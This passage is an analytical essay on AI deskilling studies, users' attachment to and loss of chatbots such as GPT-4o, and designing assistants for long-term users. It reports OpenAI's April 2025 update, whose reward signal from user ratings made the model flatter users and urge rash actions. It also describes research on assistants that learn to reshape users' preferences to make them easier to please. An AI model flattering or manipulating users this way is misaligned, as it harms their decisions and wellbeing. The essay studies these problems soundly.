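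Endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before they started using AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers couldn't randomly assign patients to the period before or after, so something else may have changed. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but adjusting for age and sex barely affected the result. Workload is harder to rule out. The centers did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. This was mainly because Poland had suspended its screening program, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier doctors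 may have been tired or short of time. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

The results from days with AI somewhat support the workload explanation. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%, though not significantly so after adjustment. If the doctors had become worse only at working unaided, we would expect the rate with AI to be above the original rate, because the same software had raised detection by about 20% in relative terms in a randomized trial. Another possible explanation is that the doctors started looking less carefully on all days.

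About two-thirds of the shortfall came from the five women among the 19 doctors. Their combined rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. An unusually high starting rate often falls on its own, and Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centers that began with the highest rates.

The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI. If the researchers are right, the doctors may still have had the skill but not fully used it. In their reply to letters about the study, they called their work hypothesis-generating.

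### Two later studies without a decline

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence on deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies found no overall decline.

For *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

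| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone than before it arrived. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss may therefore fade once people work alone again. That recovery wouldn't help much when an assistant hands back a task, because the person is usually still using it regularly, as the Polish doctors were.

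The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI hadn't improved their detection while it was on, so they may have largely ignored it and therefore had little reason to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

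*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a three-year study at one Japanese center, compared 4,712 examinations in rooms with and without AI. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, notes that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths. That would harm patients examined with AI even if no doctor had lost any skill.

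### Giving up on fractions

Short experiments can randomly assign people to use AI, which the colonoscopy studies didn't do. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people worked on 15 fraction problems, the easiest being like 5/6 − 1/3. Some had an AI assistant for the first 12 and could type "answer?" to get the solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning for the last three. The others worked alone throughout. Anyone could skip a problem.

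The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. In each cell below, the first figure is for people who had just lost the AI and the second is for those who never had it. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Experiment | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% | 23% and 15% |
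| Fractions, second version | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% | 19% and 16% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% | 16% and 10% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by using the AI. In the second experiment, which used an unaided pretest instead, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer significant. Both gaps were significant in the reading experiment.

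These adults presumably learned fractions years earlier and are unlikely to have forgotten them in ten minutes. Some of the gap comes from people giving up, but those who had lost the AI also gave more wrong answers. One likely reason is that the other group had just practiced on the earlier problems without help. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may give up because instant answers change their sense of how long a task should take, and because people who never struggle alone don't find out what they can do.

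Participants received the same pay whether they solved a problem, got it wrong or skipped it, so they had less reason to keep going than someone filling in their own tax return. The test also came immediately after a 10–15 minute session, so we don't know whether the effect would last until the next day or build up over months.

### Learning a programming library with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn a new skill while AI helps them. The two Anthropic researchers asked 52 software engineers to complete a task with an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. All could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant.

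On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%. According to Anthropic, the gap was largest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The Decoder reports that engineers without AI ran into more errors specific to the library, which apparently helped them understand it.

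The AI group had learned less of what they would need to take over if the AI's code failed, though they hadn't lost any skill, because the library was new to them. A person who can't debug may also catch few of the AI's errors, even after reading every line it writes. The experiment didn't follow the engineers beyond the quiz. They might have caught up after a month of using the library, though those who never used it again would have had little reason to.

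### Hints, explanations and pieces of the answer

What people ask an assistant for seems to affect how much they learn. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of people with AI said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who wanted hints may have been more motivated from the start. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, too, engineers who used AI for conceptual questions learned more than other AI users.

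Liu and colleagues also cite a randomized trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high school students practiced mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them reduced this harm, though the trial doesn't show that it prevented all of it. Tutoring-style help therefore looks better than handing over answers.

Help doesn't become tutoring just because people get less of it. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 132 people solved puzzles that required putting six objects in the right order. They worked alone for 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to a simulated AI, then alone again for 8 minutes. One group could ask the AI to reveal the position of one object per puzzle, and another could ask for three. The AI was always right, but people lost part of a point for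 using it.

People who could get only one object's position from the AI did worst in the final round, though the evidence that they did worse than the group without AI was weak (p = 0.08). They hadn't done better while they had the AI either. Wu and colleagues suspect that the hints interrupted people's thinking without making the puzzle much easier. Some hints repeated a position the puzzle had already given. Being told where one object went didn't teach people a method, though a suggestion about which clue to start with might have.

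The group that could get three positions solved puzzles faster while the AI was available. Afterwards, it did about as well on average as the group without AI, but results differed by starting skill. In the final round, participants who had started out weaker placed 2.63 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.36 for similar people without AI. Stronger participants placed 5.19, compared with 4.82 for similar people without AI. The weaker participants had asked for help on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for the stronger ones, and had spent less time thinking before they asked.

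Across both AI groups, people who asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles later took 116 seconds per puzzle. People with similar initial scores who had used no AI took 78 seconds and made fewer mistakes. Lighter users did about as well as similar people without AI. As with the fractions, people chose how much help to take, so these comparisons don't prove that heavy use caused the difference. The whole study took about an hour.

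### Better ways to hand a task back

A person who is losing a skill needs practice before an emergency. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and measure doctors' performance both with and without it. An accounting assistant could leave one ordinary return a month to the accountant and check it afterwards. The accountant would then practice on returns where the assistant can catch mistakes before facing one that the assistant can't handle.

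That wouldn't work for someone who has never prepared a return. If the deadline is tomorrow, the assistant should direct them to a qualified person. If there is time to learn, it could ask them to attempt a step, explain what went wrong and gradually give less help.

People who know how to do the task but give up may just need a smaller part of it to do. The assistant could fill in everything it is sure of and say, "You need to compare two figures, which takes about five minutes." This would address the expectation of instant answers that Liu and colleagues describe, though their experiments didn't test it.

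An assistant often won't know which kind of user it has. It can ask when the person last did the task alone, but people may misjudge their own ability, as many drivers with GPS did. In the puzzle experiment, weaker participants with the more informative AI were more likely than stronger ones to think they had found a strategy. An unaided attempt gives better evidence. Ordinary usage data won't reveal much. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such data capture people using existing skills far better than they capture people forming new ones. For example, a log of 200 finished tax returns looks much the same whether or not the accountant could have prepared any of them without help.

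Users can also refuse to be taught. Liu and colleagues expect measures such as tutoring modes to help only slightly, because people will still be tempted to ask AI for the answer.

### Skills that are no longer worth keeping

Some skills may not be worth preserving. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery didn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to know how, because the newer techniques can deal with many of those complications.

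In Chehade's example, the technology took over the emergencies as well as the routine work. The argument is weaker when people still need the skill in case the tool fails, for example during a cyberattack. The argument fails when people need the skill to check the tool's work, as in debugging, or to learn something else. For example, a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even though an adult can leave fractions to a calculator.

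*Training for Obsolescence?* (2025), an economic model, explores a case in which AI replaces intermediate skills while basic knowledge and advanced expertise keep their value. Even if this happens, students may still need to learn intermediate skills that no employer will pay for, because people usually need those skills to become experts.

For colonoscopy, we can roughly estimate how often AI would have to be unavailable for the loss of skill to outweigh its benefit. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 examinations at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities randomly chosen to receive AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a difference of about 5 points in AI's favor. If doctors do 6 points worse without AI, as in Poland, introducing it still raises average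 detection unless it is unavailable in more than about 45% of examinations. In Poland, the AI was off for nearly half of the examinations after its introduction because a trial was under way. A hospital that buys the software for routine use would probably have it on nearly all the time.

This estimate combines two very different groups of hospitals and counts every adenoma equally. Finding more adenomas also may not prevent more cancers, and the American study found no significant difference in how many cancers doctors detected.

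Van de Sande and colleagues call the change "skill reallocation", because a doctor who puts less effort into spotting growths can put more into seeing every part of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. Although a hospital will notice when the AI is off, it may not notice when the AI misses something. In the American study, AI did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancer. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors will look for the AI's markings instead of the growths themselves. Doctors who do this could miss serrated lesions even when the AI is on.

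## Emotional attachment and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

Losing a software tool can make work harder, but people who lose a chatbot they confide in may also grieve for it. Some users did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model it had introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024. The withdrawal could distress someone who had talked to GPT-4o every night for a year but make no difference to a new user.

A replacement can be more accurate than the old model and still upset people because it's different. The formula for expected harm doesn't include this effect.

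### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that users spent the weekend posting examples and complaining about its relentless positivity. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

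The cause was partly how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

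Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the pre-release tests tracked flattery. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction. Someone who asks whether to quit their job might give an encouraging answer a thumbs-up that evening and regret the decision three months later.

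OpenAI also said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. The company gave no figures, so we can't tell whether existing users had started to confide in ChatGPT or new users had done so from the start. Either way, flattery had become more dangerous, because it is only irritating in feedback on a slogan but can do real harm when the user is deciding whether to leave a partner.

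Few people had time to get used to the flattering version, so users lost little when OpenAI removed it after three days. By August, some had been using GPT-4o for more than a year.

### GPT-5 and the return of the old model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from its consumer apps. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI provided no transition period. ChatGPT also reopened old conversations with the closest GPT-5 model, so a user could return to a months-old chat and get replies from a different model.

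Some users had treated the older models as therapists or friends, as Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. Their protests led OpenAI to reverse its withdrawal of GPT-4o within days. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*, attributes the reversal to anger at GPT-5's colder persona. However, the company restored GPT-4o only for paying customers. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* objected that the $20 monthly fee left many vulnerable users without it.

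Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Platformer reported that he later told reporters OpenAI had expected almost everyone to welcome a better model, but he also said that few people had intense relationships with one.

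Some users protested for practical reasons rather than out of grief. OpenAI says that some wanted more time to move creative work to the new model, and others complained that their usual prompts no longer worked as well. It's also unclear how much of the attachment came from long use. Some people may have preferred GPT-4o's warmth from their first conversation, in which case they lost a product they liked rather than one they had adapted to. If new users also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 in a blind comparison, that would support this explanation.

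### Retirement in 2026

After restoring GPT-4o, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to Willison. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove the model from ChatGPT again, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said that newer models now had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that retiring the model would free OpenAI to improve the ones most people used.

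OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 500,000 people. The 0.1% figure also understates demand, because nonpaying users couldn't choose GPT-4o, and someone who used it once a week would be counted only one day in seven.

Fortune (2026) reported that some users tried to keep the model by building their own version of it through OpenAI's API, which lets outside software use the company's models. Others may have switched to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had made warmer in response to the protests. Any who did soon had to move again, because OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

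The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that people could run it themselves. The remaining API versions are due to close on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) describes users mourning GPT-5.6 as well and calling its replacement inferior.

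On July 15, 2026, at least two large platforms in China removed the companion characters that users had made. New national rules took effect the same day. They prohibit services from inducing emotional dependence that damages users' real relationships, and they ban virtual partners for minors. This case is closer to a withdrawal meant to protect users than the retirement of GPT-4o, which OpenAI didn't present that way.

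Adults also lost their companions. 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten users for *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"). One ran a hot-pot restaurant, often worked until almost 1 a.m. and then messaged her companion that she had finally finished. On the last evening, she wrote that she was on her way home to cook and got an error message saying the companion no longer existed. A graduate student learned of the removal 12 days ahead but couldn't transfer her chats because another user had created the character.

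These accounts show that a change meant to protect users can hurt some of them. Journalists look for people with a loss to describe, so the accounts can't show how many users were hurt, how long their distress lasted or how many users were better off afterwards.

### How quickly attachment forms

Several experiments have followed people from their first conversations with a chatbot. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. Another 60 people used the internet and AI as usual.

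Ratings of attachment to AI rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second, a difference of 33 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 64). These percentages sound larger than the changes were, because someone who moves from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" about feeling attached doubles their score on a five-point scale. Still, 36 of the 89 said at the end that they felt attached. One wrote that ChatGPT knew things about them that close friends didn't, and added, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

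Ratings of dependence, which covered signs such as excessive use and loss of control, rose about equally in both groups. Attachment grew without a detectable additional rise in dependence, at least over five weeks. The groups were similar at the start in gender, mental health and previous AI use. But only 149 of the 240 people invited completed the study, and those who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to leave. The researchers deliberately recruited lonely people, so others might become attached more slowly.

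In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues tested whether people who already had a companion on Replika or Character.ai would come to see a new chatbot the same way. They surveyed 303 users about their own companions. Then 110 of those users began weekly chats with a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had no character beyond an instruction to be a companion and listen. After each chat, the users rated the chatbot on the 22 scales used in the survey.

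The table shows how far the new chatbot's average ratings fell below those of people's own companions on three of the seven-point scales.

| Rating | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the bond, such as finding it irreplaceable | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Expected distress at losing it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

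In the first week, people rated the new chatbot much as they rated their own companion, perhaps because they expected it to be similar. In the second week, their ratings of the two differed significantly on most scales, and from the third week the gap began to close on 16 of the 22. By then, the difference in attachment was no longer significant. However, only 84 people completed the fourth week, and the gap may have narrowed partly because people who disliked the chatbot dropped out.

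This is encouraging for a company that wants to replace a model, because attached users may warm to the new one within weeks. But after four weeks, participants still expected losing the new chatbot to distress them less than losing their own companion. Users could therefore come to enjoy a replacement fairly soon without it making up for the loss of the old one. The experiment didn't test a real loss, since participants could keep their companions throughout.

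People's ratings of their own companions also predicted their ratings of the new chatbot. If attachment carries over in this way, taking away one model may not make a person less likely to become attached to the next.

### Heavy use and loneliness

One reason to discourage attachment would be that it harms people. The largest of these experiments is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

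Neither assignment had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

The second result doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation but let each person choose how much to use the chatbot. Suppose 100 lonely people and 100 others get a chatbot that has no effect on loneliness. If 60 of the lonely people and 20 of the others become heavy users, 75% of heavy users will be lonely, compared with 33% of light users. Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were at the start, but it's harder to adjust for events during the month. For example, a breakup in the second week may make someone lonelier and also lead them to talk to the chatbot more.

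A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that people using voice did better than people using text for the same amount of time. Comparing people by time spent partly undoes the random assignment. If an engaging voice leads even contented people to chat for half an hour, while only lonely people type for that long, voice will appear to reduce loneliness among half-hour users. The main analysis, which found no significant effect of voice, is more reliable.

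The companion paper also found that after four weeks, participants as a whole were less lonely and spent less time with others. Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so the results can't show whether the chatbot caused either change.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller experiment that included the missing comparison. For two weeks, 296 new university students either texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. 404 Media describes a longer study that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and linked chatbot use with loneliness, but those people also chose how much to use chatbots.

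These studies provide little evidence that chatbots cure loneliness, and they don't establish that chatbots make people lonelier. None of them tested what happens when someone loses a chatbot companion after years of use.

### Withdrawing, changing or keeping a model

Whether to withdraw a model at once, phase it out or keep it depends on how much harm the model does and how much its users would suffer from the change. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people are attached to an old model. Removing it overnight seriously distresses 12 of them. A three-month transition reduces that to 4, but the model keeps doing harm during those months. The table shows how many people are seriously harmed over a year, depending on how many the old model harms each month.

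| Policy for attached users | Old model harms nobody | It harms 2 a month | It harms 10 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it at once | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Phase it out over three months | 4 | 10 | 34 |
| Keep it for the year | 0 | 24 | 120 |

Each policy is best in one column. But for 1,000 new users who haven't become attached, removing the model causes no distress, so immediate removal is at least as good as the alternatives in every column. Continuing to offer them the model would also create more attached users, so removing it later would cause more distress. The example ignores the old model's benefits, which would favor keeping it.

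Abrupt withdrawal is easiest to justify when the behavior is dangerous and few people have adapted to it, as in April 2025. Giving notice then would have left the flattering version more time to encourage rash decisions. Even when users are attached to a model, a company might reasonably withdraw it at once if it were urging people to harm themselves. The August 2025 withdrawal is harder to defend on these grounds. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days and kept it for another six months, so it presumably didn't think the model was that dangerous.

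Withdrawing a model gradually gives people time to save conversations, try the replacement and tell someone that they're finding it hard. OpenAI already gives organizations limited-time access to older models while they adapt their work, under *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Business customers could use GPT-4o in their customized chatbots until April 3, seven weeks after other users lost it. People who confide in a model may need that time at least as much as organizations do.

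A company can also change a model's style little by little. GPT-4o had received five major updates in its first year, so the model that people missed in August was already quite different from the one they had first used. Gradual change may therefore be easier to accept, but it can also hide a bad change. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle.

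The four behaviors work differently during a transition. A new model can answer directly in a style close to the old model's, which spares attached users a shock but may preserve whatever was harmful in that style. A warning that the old model will be withdrawn helps people who read it and have somewhere to move their chats. Asking users to choose a date for the switch gives them some control, and because the request comes only once, they have reason to read it. Handing the conversation back, by suggesting that the user talk to a friend, suits a new user who has friends to call, but someone who has confided only in the chatbot for two years may have nobody to call that night.

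The argument for keeping the old model is that adults should be free to choose their own company. Some users told Altman that the old model had been good for their mental health, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman revealed the heartbreaking truth behind its users' attachment*. The restaurant owner's late-night messages may have made a hard job easier without keeping her from anyone. In the study by Chandra and colleagues, attachment grew without an increase in dependence, so attachment alone is weak evidence that a person needs protecting. If people value the conversations for their own sake, it matters less that a chatbot eases loneliness no better than writing in a journal.

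The choice isn't entirely the user's own, though. A company decides how warm a model is and may train it on ratings that reward agreement. Users also become attached without knowing how long the model will be available. These points justify telling people early that a model is temporary, but they don't clearly justify taking it away from someone who knows this and still wants it.

A company could respect existing attachments and limit new ones by keeping an old model available only to people who already use it. OpenAI's compromise in August 2025 instead offered GPT-4o to subscribers, including new ones, but not to free users, even those who had used it every day for a year.

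Keeping a model available also takes money and staff time, and the total grows with each model kept because people miss it. Publishing the weights would spare OpenAI the cost of running GPT-4o and let its users keep it indefinitely. But if the model turned out to encourage someone's worst impulses, OpenAI couldn't correct the published copies the way it rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

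## Whether to design for present users or for long-term users

OpenAI had to decide what to do about GPT-4o after people had grown attached to it. A developer can also think about users' habits before they form. It can choose the behavior that works best for present users, with today's habits, or for long-term users, with the habits that years of use would produce.

These aims can conflict. In an invented example, an assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong. Under behavior A, it simply answers. Under behavior B, it also flags doubtful claims, and the friction of reading the flags harms users as much as 1 uncaught error per 100 uses. Present users catch 60% of errors under A and 70% under B. People who have used an assistant with the same behavior for years catch 10% under A and 40% under B. The table shows the total harm per 100 uses, calculated by adding the friction to the result of the harm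 formula.

| | Total harm under A | Uncaught errors under B | Friction under B | Total harm under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present users | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Long-term users | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

A is better for present users and B is better for long-term users. The flags prevent 0.5 errors among present users and 1.5 among long-term users, so the two groups' interests conflict only if the friction from the flags does as much harm as 0.5 to 1.5 errors. The flags would be worth showing to everyone if the friction were as harmful as 0.3 errors, and to nobody if it were as harmful as 2.

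If half of all uses come from long-term users, A and B tie at 3.25. Long-term users would account for half of the uses even if they were only a quarter of the users, provided they used the assistant three times as often as others.

B also has to keep working for years. If long-term users got so used to the flags that they caught only 30% of errors, B's total would rise to 4.5 and it would lose its advantage.

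Designing for long-term users can mean making an assistant less cautious. If years of use leave accountants unable to prepare tax returns themselves, an assistant designed for them would hand fewer difficult ones back to them.

### Why tests on existing users can mislead

A developer would normally compare A and B by trying both on existing users for a few weeks. The economist Robert Lucas made a general objection to this kind of reasoning in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists were using patterns in past data to predict the effects of new policies, but Lucas argued that those patterns partly reflect how people had adapted to the old policies, so they can change when the policy does. For example, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher. But if a government deliberately keeps inflation high, workers and companies come to expect it and set wages and prices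 accordingly, so unemployment may not fall.

Similarly, a catch rate of 60% describes people who are used to today's assistant, and they may behave differently after years with another one. Srinivasan and Thomason raise this objection to a system by Bhatt and colleagues that learns from people's past behavior which kind of AI help to show them. The system assumes that people will keep responding to each kind of help in the same way, but experience with that help changes how much they trust it and therefore how much they rely on it.

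In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues put the problem in mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ be the model that a developer releases and D(θ) the distribution of cases that results from releasing it. The loss ℓ(Z; φ) measures how badly a model φ does on a case Z. The expected loss of φ on the cases that θ has produced is then:

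*R(θ, φ) = E[ℓ(Z; φ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)*

A choice s is stable if nothing else would do better on the cases that s has produced:

*R(s, s) ≤ R(s, φ) for every φ*

A choice o is optimal if it does at least as well on the cases it produces as any other choice does on the cases that choice would produce:

*R(o, o) ≤ R(θ, θ) for every θ*

Two more invented figures illustrate the difference in the flagging example. People who have had plain answers for years aren't used to reading flags, so they catch only 25% of errors when flags first appear. People who have had flags for years are still alert when the flags first disappear, so they catch 50%.

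| Users' habits | Harm if shown A | Harm if shown B |
|---|---|---|
| Formed by years of A | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| Formed by years of B | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Suppose the developer has used B for years. A short test shows that removing the flags would reduce harm from 4.0 to 2.5, so the developer switches to A. Users gradually relax, and harm rises to 4.5. The developer then tests the flags again, finds that they would raise harm to 4.75, and keeps A. Each test was accurate for the users in it, but the developer has moved from B, which is optimal, to A, which is stable but leaves users worse off.

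*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) calls a predictor stable if the data it induces can't show that the predictor is suboptimal. In the example, the developer could therefore study the logs of A's users for years without learning that B's users would have been better off.

Companies adjust their assistants to suit existing users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that the company shortened some models' default thinking time in January because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. In March, it reduced unnecessary caveats in ChatGPT's answers, partly in response to feedback. Both changes may be improvements, but users' preferences in the weeks around a change don't show how much they will check the assistant's answers a year later.

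Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable choice if the loss function is suitably smooth and curved and the distribution responds only weakly to the model. Under a further condition on the loss, that choice is close to the optimal one, and the maximum distance between them is proportional to how strongly the distribution responds. A developer can therefore worry less about habits that barely react to the assistant. When the response is strong, retraining may never settle, and a developer could keep removing warnings because users are alert, then restoring them because users have relaxed.

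These proofs apply to models with numbers that a developer can adjust by small amounts, such as a credit score, rather than to a choice between two behaviors. They also assume that the same model always produces the same distribution. But people bring habits from earlier versions, so a release may affect an experienced user differently from a newcomer.

To find out which behavior is best, a developer has to let habits form under each one. It could give B to a random 1% of new users from their first day and keep it for a year. Of a million uses, 10,000 would involve B, initially doing as much harm as 50 extra errors, compared with 5,000 if everyone had B. The hard part is keeping everything else equal for a year, because companies now replace their models every few months.

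### Whose preferences count

An optimal choice in this mathematical sense can still be objectionable. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction about it. With one choice of numbers, repeated retraining settles on predicting a 75% chance of heads, which is accurate. The optimal prediction is 83%, even though the true chance is then 77%. The exaggerated prediction has a lower expected squared error because it makes the coin land heads more often, so the outcome is easier to predict.

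An assistant could likewise get better results by making its users easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask whose preferences should count when this can happen. In their example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging better habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the original request.

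Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an assistant could have and find serious flaws in all of them. Four of these objectives bear closely on the choice between designing for present users and designing for long-term users.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at the start | The assistant may prevent a legitimate change of mind |
| The person at each moment | It may pay to change the person into someone easier to please |
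| The person at the end | Earlier objections carry no weight |
| Every version of the person | There may be nothing helpful that all of them accept |

One example of judging moment by moment involves Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would value them if he came to believe them. The first one he sees scores −100, and each later one scores +100. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up his reactions gets the highest total by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

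Always following a person's original wishes can fail too. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, badly wants to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep him writing poetry however unhappy he became.

Measuring satisfaction over a longer period doesn't reliably solve the problem. It does reveal that clickbait, which looks good after one click, loses users' trust. But it also gives a system more time to benefit from changing someone's preferences, as with Bob.

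The flagging example seems to avoid these difficulties only in part. An uncaught error is harmful whatever the user prefers, but how bad the friction is depends on who judges it. If people who are used to plain answers consider the flags as bad as 2 errors per 100 uses, B's total for long-term users rises to 5.0, which is higher than A's. They might be right that their time matters more than the errors, or they might underestimate the errors because they no longer notice most of them.

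Carroll and colleagues' last objective allows an assistant to influence someone only if every version of that person would consider the result at least as good as having no assistant. This protects Bob, but it can rule out nearly everything useful. The researchers still think acceptable trade-offs are possible, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a complete theory of how to do it.

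### The case for present users

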